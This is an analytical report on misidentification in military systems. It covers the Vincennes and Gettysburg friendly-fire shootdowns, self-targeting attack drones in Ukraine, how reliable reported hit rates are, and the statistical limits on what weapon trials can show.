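| Course | Nearly constant, inside the airliner's assigned corridor | Turning towards an attack position |

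The F-14 label probably came from another aircraft's signal. A crew member selected the airliner on a separate IFF display as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. The display picked up replies only from a set distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand as the aircraft approached, but nobody did so for almost 90 seconds. The investigators think it picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, helped by atmospheric conditions that carried signals unusually far. The main Aegis computers never attached the military code to the airliner, but the crew member reported an F-14 and others accepted the report. This was a form of track confusion caused by an operator rather than the tracking software.

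The altitude error was different because the correct figure was available. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted it had to read a small display on a console. In the last half-minute or so before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending. Three others supported this, though perhaps not independently. The captain's air defence adviser could have checked the console directly in front of him but passed on the reports. The investigators suggested that the petty officer had confused range with altitude, or that stress had led him to distort the data to fit the F-14 he expected. They could not recover what the captain and the adviser had called up on their consoles, so the tapes are better evidence of the data Aegis held than of what those two officers saw.

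Heavy air traffic and a fight at sea made the decision harder. Eighteen commercial air routes crossed the Persian Gulf and covered at least half its navigable area. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area controlled from Oman. The Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats. When one of its guns jammed, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the control room.

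The airport was so close that the crew had little time. Aegis detected the airliner at a range of 47 nautical miles, and the captain turned the firing key about seven minutes later. He had known of a possible threat for less than four of those minutes. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that operating close to a land airfield could severely erode the advantages of a long-range radar. An aircraft detected 200 miles away over open ocean would have taken about half an hour to reach the ship at the same speed.

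Crowe also listed six problems that the captain could not control or discount. Four concerned the aircraft: it had taken off from a military airfield, was heading for the ship, gave off no distinctive radar signals, and did not answer warnings. All four were true of an airliner on its normal route. If an airliner and a fighter are equally likely to produce certain evidence, that evidence should not change anyone's estimate of which one is approaching, however much of it accumulates.

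An aircraft's failure to answer a warning was especially weak evidence that it was hostile. The investigators found that the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft a ship was addressing, and they thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June 1988, a British Airways flight turned as the USS Halyburton instructed and nearly collided with another civil aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, only two of the 150 challenges that American ships issued went to commercial aircraft, so crews may have learned to assume that any aircraft they challenged was military.

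The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft and saw it climbing. Two of its crew recalled identifying it as a civil flight, and its captain decided that it was no threat. This was easier to judge from the Sides because the aircraft was not heading towards it. Still, the Sides crew reached the right conclusion with a less advanced combat system, which suggests that the Vincennes crew's difficulty came more from their situation and how the data was presented than from the radar.

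The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. One of the ship's automatic rules labelled certain approaching aircraft as assumed enemies, but only at speeds of 1,150 to 2,200 knots, three to six times the airliner's. A fully automatic Aegis would not necessarily have been safer, because standing orders told crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Software programmed to follow that order would have given the label to every airliner leaving Bandar Abbas. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. He recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

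### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired on two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that the ship's version of Aegis was among the most modern in service, with far better sensors and networking than the Vincennes had. The crew mistook one jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had attacked the ships that night. That jet's two aviators ejected before the Gettysburg's missile hit. About a minute later, a second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other F/A-18. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the crew targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

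The identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment on the Gettysburg was unreliable, whereas on the Vincennes, Aegis had the right information and the crew misread it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators who described intermittent IFF faults, including out-of-date signals on the displays and replies that the system failed to match with other tracks. Link 16, the data network through which aircraft and ships share their positions, had failed repeatedly in the days and hours before the shootdown. The crew on watch did not know that the IFF was not working.

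The Defense Science Board proposed a network of this kind as part of its answer to isolated Patriot batteries. The Gettysburg case shows a weakness in this approach, which is that a friendly aircraft that disappears from the network becomes unidentified, and a crew that believes the network is working will take the missing signal as evidence that the aircraft is not friendly. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes a crew relying on displays that were less accurate than the crew assumed.

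The sky was also busy. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the jet the Gettysburg shot down was among a wave of F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman after a mission against the Houthis. Earlier that evening, commanders had reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend against incoming drones and missiles. Some radio messages went unacknowledged as the aircraft came back, and observers on the Gettysburg thought that all of them had landed. If that were true, any aircraft still approaching the ships had to be something else. At that point, a list of the aircraft still flying would have been more useful than a system better at recognising them.

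Sharing the space with friendly aircraft also reduced what the ship could detect. The Gettysburg had to limit its radar coverage while its own helicopter landed, and it restored full coverage only shortly before firing. An early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble at the same time. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group, so its crew had little practice working with the rest of the group.

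Corrections came too late to stop the second shot. At about the time of the first launch, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the crew had labelled a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, investigators found that the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. People were supervising throughout, but the two engagements took about a minute. The delay before correction, a factor in Scharre's definition of risk, was several times longer than the interval between shots.

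Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators blamed the Gettysburg's captain most heavily and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The 1988 investigators found that the captain of the Vincennes had acted prudently. The findings differ partly because the 1988 investigators judged the captain on the information he had received and used, much of which was wrong, while the Gettysburg's investigators judged the decision against all the information available. By that second standard, the captain of the Vincennes might have been judged more harshly, since consoles a short distance away showed the correct altitude.

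### Close-in guns and weapons against drones

Close-in guns are more automatic than the missiles on either cruiser, but few of their errors are on public record. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of metal meant to confuse missiles, and the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at it. A few of the rounds hit the Missouri. During an exercise in the Pacific in June 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Phalanx assesses targets by their speed and path, which were much the same for the aircraft and the target behind it.

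Crews often keep automatic guns from firing freely when friendly traffic is near, so the short list of accidents does not prove that the guns rarely make mistakes. On the Vincennes, one Phalanx was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with its "hold fire" setting on, which kept it from firing. The crew shot down the airliner with missiles that a person had to launch. A fair estimate of a gun's error rate would need the number of hours it was free to fire and the number of friendly objects that came within range during those hours.

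Operators of counter-drone weapons may correctly classify a target as a drone and still fire on a friendly one. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American Reaper drone over the Red Sea after failing to identify its owner. Both missiles missed. In February 2026, according to members of Congress, the US military used a laser near Fort Hancock, Texas, to shoot down a drone that belonged to US Customs and Border Protection. A classifier that separates drones from birds would have been right both times, and only an identification signal or a shared record of flights could have shown that the drones were friendly. Neither case is known to have involved a weapon that chose its own target, so they are evidence about crowded airspace and identification more than about autonomy.

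### When people fire on the wrong aircraft

Pilots who choose their own targets make similar mistakes. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, a Kuwaiti pilot reportedly shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait. All the crews ejected safely. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz just after Iran had launched drones and missiles towards merchant ships and American forces in the area. Its pilot also ejected. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports US Central Command's preliminary finding that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

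*CENTCOM подтвердило, что американский F-16 был сбит в результате ошибочной атаки* (2026), an article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, cites a New York Times report that the other aircraft's crew may have mistaken the F-16 for an Iranian missile. If so, they made the same mistake as the Gettysburg's crew and the Patriot units. In each case, people were expecting missiles, or software was set up to detect them, while friendly aircraft were also in the air. Because people also make this error without an automatic protocol, such a protocol cannot fully explain it.

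The early account of the F-16's loss may still change. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, Crowe announced that the airliner had been diving, outside its usual air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that the investigation found the airliner had been climbing inside its corridor at 400 to 475 miles an hour. Crowe's errors matched what the crew had believed, which suggests that the first official account of an accident may repeat the mistake that caused it.

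These incidents do not show whether people or automatic systems make more errors. Nobody has published how many friendly aircraft Kuwaiti and American pilots met and correctly left alone in 2026, so their error rate cannot be compared with the Patriot's one in 20,500 flights. Even with that figure, the comparison would not fully separate human errors from automatic ones, because fighter pilots depend on radar, IFF and data links, and Patriot crews could intervene in what their software did.

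A software flaw can cause a larger accident than one person's error. The Kuwaiti pilot's error, as reported, led to the loss of three aircraft in one place and ended when the pilot stopped firing. Patriot units with the same software would all have shared any flaw in its recognition criteria until engineers changed the software or commanders changed the protocol. The F/A-18 was lost the week after the Tornado.

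### What the inquiries leave uncounted

Investigators start from a failure and look backwards, so they learn which faults were present but not how often the same faults do no harm. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the Gettysburg's IFF problem, for example, was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet, and the Navy has spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the sustained fighting in the region. If many of them had the same fault and did not shoot down a friendly jet, the fault was dangerous but rarely enough on its own to cause an accident. Investigators cannot tell from one ship how much the fault raised the risk.

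Near misses could fill part of this gap, but they usually come to light only when something worse happens. The Gettysburg's targeting of a third F/A-18 became public because investigators were examining the loss of the first. The radar lock on the F-16 in 2003 became an incident because the pilot fired back. When a crew labels a friendly aircraft as hostile and corrects the label a few seconds later, no aircraft is lost and there is usually no inquiry.

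The number of accidents depends on how they are defined. An analyst told the American Homefront Project (2025) that accidental shootdowns are rare and that the last one before the Gettysburg's was by the Vincennes in 1988. That count leaves out the A-6 in 1996 and the two aircraft that Patriots shot down in 2003. After the F-16's loss, the Pentagon said it would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", so anyone searching future records will need both phrases.

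Experts with the same evidence may also disagree about causes. Crowe thought it unlikely that the false reports of descent had determined the Vincennes captain's decision to fire. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region and reviewed the same inquiry, thought the last of those reports might have been pivotal. The captain himself testified that altitude was one piece of information among many. Recordings cannot show what he would have done if someone had told him that the aircraft was climbing.

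The causes a report lists also affect what people learn from an accident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the Gettysburg shootdown to limited joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. This short summary omits the IFF and Link 16 faults that the full investigation describes. Its readers would conclude that the Navy needed better training, and readers of the fuller accounts would conclude that it also needed better software, but neither group could calculate how many shootdowns each remedy would prevent.

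Secrecy limits how far outsiders can check these inquiries. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and Breaking Defense describes the Gettysburg report as the most heavily redacted of those the Navy released on the Truman's deployment. The Vincennes investigators had excellent data from their own side but lacked the airliner's flight recorder, which they had asked Iran to provide. In all three inquiries, Americans investigated American forces, although the Gettysburg's investigators did blame the ship's captain.

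Armed forces could collect better figures without waiting for another accident. Aegis already recorded its tracks and many of the crew's button presses in 1988. Similar recordings from uneventful days would show how many friendly and civil aircraft each unit tracked, how many it temporarily labelled hostile, and how crowded the sky was at those times.

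## Combat reports: drones that choose their own targets

Evidence about drones that choose their own targets in the ongoing war in Ukraine comes mostly from wreckage, interviews and manufacturers' claims. Investigators of the Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns, by contrast, could replay recorded tracks and question the crews. The evidence from Ukraine is also easy to misread, because many drones that news reports call AI-guided do not choose their own targets.

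### Holding a lock and choosing a target

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight of the Lupynis, a small attack drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. A pilot steered the drone, selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, and let go of the stick when a red flash showed that the drone had locked on. The onboard computer then flew the drone to the car. The computer controls only the last 500 metres of a flight, and the company says that people select the target. Locking on lets a drone finish its attack even if jamming cuts the radio link.

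A drone that chooses its own target receives only a destination and a set of object types to look for. UNN reports that it heads for the object that most closely matches what it has in memory, so any similar object in view could become the target. A drone already locked onto a target only has to follow that object without switching to a nearby one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone searches for a truck within 500 metres of a point, and its software wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the other vehicles it examines. In farmland with one vehicle per square kilometre, the chance that it would accept at least one of them is under 1 per cent. In a town with 200 per square kilometre, the circle holds about 157 vehicles and the chance is 79 per cent. Now suppose the drone is already locked onto its target, and the lock can slip only to a vehicle within 10 metres. If vehicles are scattered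 at random, the chance that another vehicle is that close is about 6 per cent in the same town, though it would be much higher in a car park.

A drone's ability to stay locked on a target still depends on the background. The commander of a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), found that the target "needed to be highly distinguishable from the background". According to the Kyiv Independent, simpler systems lock on to a set of pixels and lose it when a vehicle drives through shadow or past trees, a problem The Fourth Law says its software has reduced. A drone that loses its lock usually misses. The person who sets the lock can also misidentify the target, especially at long range. A pilot interviewed by The Gaze credited AI guidance with a hit 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank.

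Drones that choose their own targets are much rarer than drones that lock onto a target an operator has chosen, and even those were rare until recently. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that only 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024 definitely had AI guidance of any kind. tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, wrote in June 2026 that software able to choose a target and decide to attack it was in early combat testing on both sides. An analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, quoted in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, said that the systems in the field still largely had a human in the loop.

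### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented attack by a self-targeting drone is a strike in Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 kilometres from the front line. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a mass-produced Russian fixed-wing drone, dived towards a petrol station there, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The main account is a New York Times investigation, which Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* retells at length.

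People made most of the decisions before launch, and the software chose only the exact object. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and loaded images of the terrain so that it could follow landmarks. Developers had trained its software to recognise certain objects, including propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to track particular objects.

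The drone never reached the object it selected because it failed to get round a building near the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The air is a simple environment for most of a flight, but a drone must avoid walls, roofs and cables in the last few hundred metres over a city. Beskrestnov says that self-guidance on to a target is technically harder for a fixed-wing drone, which also cannot hover while its software works out a path. In an open field, there would have been no wall to hit and probably no one nearby.

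The choice of targets also added to the danger. Local air defence officials say Russia's tests in the city were aimed at petrol pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres. A petrol station's tanks may be easy to recognise, but customers and staff are usually close by.

### What investigators recovered and what they inferred

The hardware is the most solid evidence. Reporters photographed Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside two Russian drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Both drones had failed to explode in earlier attacks, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the New York Times article. The photographs therefore show that Russia was putting these computers in drones it sent to Zaporizhzhia, but readers have to rely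 on Ukrainian officials for what was inside the fatal drone.

Those officials say its computer was not encrypted, so experts could read the terrain images and the code that listed the objects it had learned to attack. If their description is accurate, the code is the best evidence that the software selected targets.

The case for self-targeting depends mainly on the code, because the other evidence is weaker. The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that flew that day gave off no radio signals, but the same could be true of drones following a fixed route. The New York Times's argument that a fixed-route drone would not need an Nvidia chip is only partly convincing, because a drone could carry the chip for navigation alone. Ukrainian intelligence found the same chip in another Russian drone, the V2U, which IBTimes Australia says navigates by comparing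 camera images with stored photographs of the terrain.

Investigators also inferred that the software selected propane tanks. The drone hit a wall, so the point of impact does not show where it was heading, and they had to work backwards from the objects it could recognise. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), said that if the findings hold up, the attack is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

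### Ukrainian tests and the claims of June 2026

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told The Times that Ukraine had also tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea in recent months. According to Цензор.НЕТ's summary, *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, he said the drones attacked fuel storage sites and military equipment and killed no civilians. Fuel depots are large and do not move, so planners can study their surroundings beforehand and choose depots with few people nearby. The absence of civilian deaths is hard to interpret without knowing the number of flights, and Ukraine cannot easily inspect the sites because Russia controls them.

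The drones in an earlier test did not need to distinguish between kinds of target. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that ten Ukrainian quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut about two years before, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, whom Tom's Hardware quoted as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." He also said that the operators had no connection to the drones and received no video.

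A drone with those instructions does not try to distinguish civilians from soldiers, so whether it kills a civilian depends on who is in the area when it arrives. The search area is therefore the only safeguard. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a contested town where planners could not be sure that every resident had left. The article treats the claim as unconfirmed. Since the drones sent back no video, the report of two deaths must rest on some other observation.

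Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, took place in more favourable surroundings. According to Ukraine, drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads armed automatically when they detected a target. Ukraine says the attack hit 41 aircraft. Few civilian objects on a military airfield look like a parked military aircraft, so the false target density was probably very low. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how reliably such drones would identify trucks on a public road.

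### Camouflage on shared roads

Ukraine has carried out such searches in 2026 with the Hornet, an American drone, striking military trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front on roads that civilians also use. Russian crews responded by painting trucks with zebra stripes. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy says in Radio Tavisupleba's *ზებრას შეფერილობის სატვირთო მანქანები* that forest green and the letter Z, a symbol of the Russian invasion, would be clear cues for recognition software. He says a paint scheme missing from the software's training images would impair detection.

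In *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says that painted stripes push vehicles "out of distribution", a deliberate distribution shift. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrain the software on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which crews will change the paint again. Photographs already show a Russian truck with a different, wavy pattern.

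Reports disagree about how well targeting software copes with camouflage. The Ukrainian company director mentioned earlier said that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that AI counters camouflage and decoys that deceive the human eye, but that models need a constant supply of new data from the field. Both can be true if software handles camouflage well only when its training data included that kind.

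Camouflage that hides soldiers can also put civilians at risk. Suppose the search munition from the earlier table is used in an area with one false target per square kilometre, and paint halves its chance of recognising the real target from 80 to 40 per cent. The share of flights that end in an attack on the real target then falls from 63 to 31 per cent. The share that end in an attack on a false target rises from 25 to 32 per cent, because munitions that would have attacked the real target keep searching. Developers might respond by broadening what the software accepts as a military truck, which would raise the risk further. De Cubber gives the example of software trained to find military buses, which should not generalise to school buses.

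### What an 80 per cent hit rate measures

Manufacturers and news reports often put the hit rate of AI-guided drones at 80 per cent. Defense Mirror's *U.S. Based AI Firm Helps Ukraine Identify Russian Targets* compares that figure with less than 50 per cent for good pilots and 10 per cent for new recruits. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that his products had raised one brigade's rate from 20 to 80 per cent, but he described the result as preliminary. The National Guard commander disputed the manufacturers' figure and called his own unit's tests "quite inconclusive".

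The success rate could rise from 20 to 80 per cent without better recognition. If a pilot hits the target in 80 per cent of flights when the radio link holds, and jamming breaks the link in three flights out of four, only 20 per cent of flights succeed. A lock that kept working after every lost link could raise that to 80 per cent even if it identified targets no better than the pilot.

The reported hit rate also depends on which flights are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 40 lock on to a target and 32 of those hit it. The hit rate is 80 per cent if only locks are counted and 32 per cent if all launches are. Neither rate measures how often the software picks the wrong object, and nor do Maven's accuracy figures.

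These hit rates combine results from different terrain, weather, seasons and target types. Recognition ranges show the effect of conditions more clearly. CSIS reports that drones recognise targets at an average of 1 kilometre in combat and at up to 2 kilometres in optimal conditions. Odessa Journal describes a Ukrainian system that recognises objects at 150 to 800 metres, depending on their type. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 150 metres in about five seconds and 800 metres in about 29, so there is much less time to correct a mistake with objects it recognises only at short range.

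In September 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets. A year later, NPR watched a drone follow a moving car. That is a sign of progress, but the test used a single car on a dirt road, and a human pilot chose the car.

### Open ground, open sky and city streets

Drones that intercept other drones work against a simpler background. The Ukrainian company SkyFall says its interceptors have made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. In a demonstration for reporters, the software spotted a replica Shahed well before the pilot could have and flew towards it once the pilot let go of the controls, according to DroneXL (2026). Few civilian objects in a wartime sky look like a Shahed, although friendly drones may. Even here, AI-assisted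 strikes made up a small share of the thousands of interceptions in all.

| Setting | What chose the target | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt road near Kyiv, test flight | Pilot | Drone followed a moving car | Reporters at a maker's demonstration |
| Sky over Ukraine | Pilot, with software spotting | Dozens of hits on Shaheds | Maker |
| Front line near Bakhmut, about 2024 | Software, told to attack everything | Two soldiers killed | Drone developer |
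| Fuel sites and equipment in Crimea | Software | No civilians killed | Former defence minister |
| Petrol station in Zaporizhzhia | Software, at a station chosen by people | Missed; three civilians killed | Ukrainian officials and experts |

The civilian deaths happened in the city, which fits the theory, but the cases also differ in the drone, its software, the target and the attackers' intentions. Russia deliberately sent its drone to a civilian petrol station, whereas Ukraine says it chose fuel depots and military equipment. A fair comparison would use the same drone and target list over both fields and city streets.

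Some experts argue that future weapons should be required to have target-recognition software, because unguided bombs and artillery shells cannot identify what they are about to hit. The argument is stronger for open ground, where the software may keep a drone from striking an empty trench. In a town, its strength depends on how often the software directs the weapon to the wrong object. A shell that misses usually lands near its aim point, but a drone that misidentifies its target can steer itself to a bus some distance away.

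### How makers and units limit the risk

A target list excludes objects the software was never meant to attack, but some lists are broad. The system described by Odessa Journal recognises infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, tanks and armoured vehicles. Because the list includes cars and minivans, nearly every vehicle in a town is a possible target unless a person chooses what to attack. A list limited to tanks and artillery would have a far lower false target density in the same town, but the system would ignore soldiers who travel by van.

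An expert quoted by UNN says that an operator can also guide the drone to the target area before the software starts to search, and warns that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. Searching a strip one kilometre wide over that distance would cover 200 square kilometres, about 250 times the area of a circle with a radius of 500 metres.

The third common safeguard is human confirmation. Iryna Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian weapons company Fire Point, told UNN that a person should make the final decision. Experts told Radio Tavisupleba that the Hornet can find and destroy targets entirely by itself, while a representative of Brave1, a Ukrainian government technology programme, said that a human always authorises drone strikes. Both statements may be correct, because Ukraine could still require human authorisation for a drone that is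 able to attack without it.

Confirmation protects people only as long as the scene stays the same. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, and an operator who has lost the link cannot call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. Longer flights after confirmation leave more time for such changes. There is also pressure to drop human confirmation. Azhnyuk told NPR that machines can decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or days, and that Ukraine would lose if Russia used AI for decisions and Ukraine refused to.

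### The flights nobody counts

Most of these accounts come from people with something to gain. Manufacturers want orders, Ukrainian officials want support against Russia, and neither army has a reason to publicise its own drones' mistakes. The accounts may still be true, but statements that are awkward for the speaker's own side deserve more weight than a hit rate reported by a manufacturer. Nvidia confirmed the hardware, though it would probably have preferred a different answer, and the National Guard commander's doubts reflect badly on his own country's drone industry.

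Failures are also much easier to notice in a city than in a field. A drone that mistakes a haystack for a truck on empty farmland leaves a small crater that nobody may investigate, but a similar error in Zaporizhzhia brings rescue workers, forensic experts and reporters. Counting only reported incidents would therefore overstate how reliable the drones are in open country. Strikes there would still endanger fewer civilians because fewer are present, but the difference in recognition errors could be smaller than it appears from the reports.

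Some widely reported strikes are not evidence of how reliably drones choose their own targets. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is one example if, as 24sata's *JEZIVO Ruski AI dron ubio tri Ukrajinca* reports, outdated maps and intelligence caused it. The total number of flights by drones that do choose their own targets is unknown. Russia began testing AI-guided Molniyas in May 2026, but drones without antennas cannot send back a record of what their software accepted or rejected. Russian reconnaissance drones may film some impacts, and Ukrainian teams recover some wreckage, but neither would show an object that the software almost attacked.

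## Test statistics: what trials in one environment say about another

Trials can supply some of the counts that combat reports lack, because testers arrange the encounters and record every mistake. A trial without mistakes puts an upper limit on a system's error rate, but only for conditions like those of the trial.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent encounter, the chance of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can reject any value of *p* that would have made such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

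*no failures in n independent trials: p is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence*

The last column of the table shows how easily a system that fails once in 1,000 encounters can pass a short trial.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
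| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | practically zero |

In 2003, Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft at a rate of about one per 20,000 flights. To show that a system's error rate is below one in 20,000 encounters, testers need about 60,000 encounters without an error. If one error occurs, they need about 95,000 encounters in total to support the same limit.

Repeating an encounter does not always add an independent trial. Testers who drive 200 trucks past a sensor 300 times each record 60,000 encounters. But if the software's mistakes depend mainly on which truck it sees, they have only 200 independent trials, and as many as 1.5 per cent of trucks could still trigger an error.

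Trial encounters also have to come from the environment where the system will be used. For example, a recogniser might wrongly attack one false target in 100,000 in open country and one in 1,000 in towns. If 99 per cent of its trial encounters are in open country, its average error rate is about one in 50,000, and it has a 30 per cent chance of completing 60,000 encounters without a mistake. If an army then uses it for missions in which 90 per cent of encounters are in towns, the rate rises to about one in 1,100. Even an error-free trial would include only 600 encounters in towns, too few by themselves to rule out an error rate of one in 200 there.

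Collecting evidence about false targets is also slow in empty country. At the density in the earlier desert example, a sensor would have to search 600,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Ukraine, to encounter 60,000 false targets. Around the busy junction, it would have to search only 6,000 square kilometres. Safety rules push live trials towards empty ranges, so the best evidence on crowded places has to come from captive flights.

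### A million combinations

An environment varies in many ways at once. Testers might list ten factors, such as light, rain, haze, wind, season, terrain, traffic, viewing angle, distance and enemy jamming, and divide each into four levels, which gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one trial a minute, day and night, testing each combination once would take almost two years, and adding an eleventh factor with four levels would raise that to about eight years. One trial without a failure shows only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate for that combination is below 95 per cent. Running 60,000 trials of each of the original combinations would require about 63 billion trials.

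Testers need far fewer trials if failures depend on only one or two factors. Ten factors at four levels produce just 720 pairs of conditions, and a well-planned set of a few dozen trials can include every pair. Those trials may still miss failures that require three or more conditions together. If one in 10,000 of the roughly one million possible combinations causes a failure, 1,000 randomly chosen trials have a 90 per cent chance of missing all of the 105 or so dangerous combinations.

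These calculations assume that testers have listed the right factors. The F-22's testers evidently left out crossing the international date line, where computers failed on eight of the aircraft. According to Scharre, who relies on a retired Air Force general's account on CNN, the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. A single test flight across the line could have exposed the fault, which no number of flights over the American mainland would have revealed. The eight failures count as little more than one observation, because the aircraft ran the same software and met the same condition.

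Faults of this kind are hard to eliminate from large programs. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines of code, so even at those lower rates 2,000 to 10,000 errors would remain. NASA reduced the known errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that software had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre considers the same labour-intensive process unfeasible for programs with millions. Most errors are harmless, but testers cannot tell from the number of errors which ones a new environment will trigger.

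### Where safe behaviour ends

Scharre argues that complex autonomous systems may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, contrary to the common claim that they are simply unpredictable. But nobody can verify their behaviour under all conditions, so operators do not know where safe behaviour ends. They may cross a limit without noticing, whereas they can learn the limits of a simple system and stay within them.

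As Scharre notes, failures in complex systems may be unlikely, but over a long enough period they are inevitable. For example, a system that fails on average once in 20,000 encounters has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in 60,000, which is the rule of three in reverse.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes *Known Unknowns*, a United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) report by Arthur Holland Michel. The report argues that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample developers use to build and verify a system. In an October 2020 video demonstration, a sensor company showed software that it said could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, a tree and a person walking through a car park were marked as identical targets.

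Errors are less dangerous once testers have seen them. If a trial shows that a camera mistakes trees for people, soldiers can watch for that mistake. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people and no trial included radiators, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until after it has fired. Holland Michel adds that an error can spread from one system to another. A reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports few civilians in an area may lead soldiers to use a weapon they would otherwise have held back.

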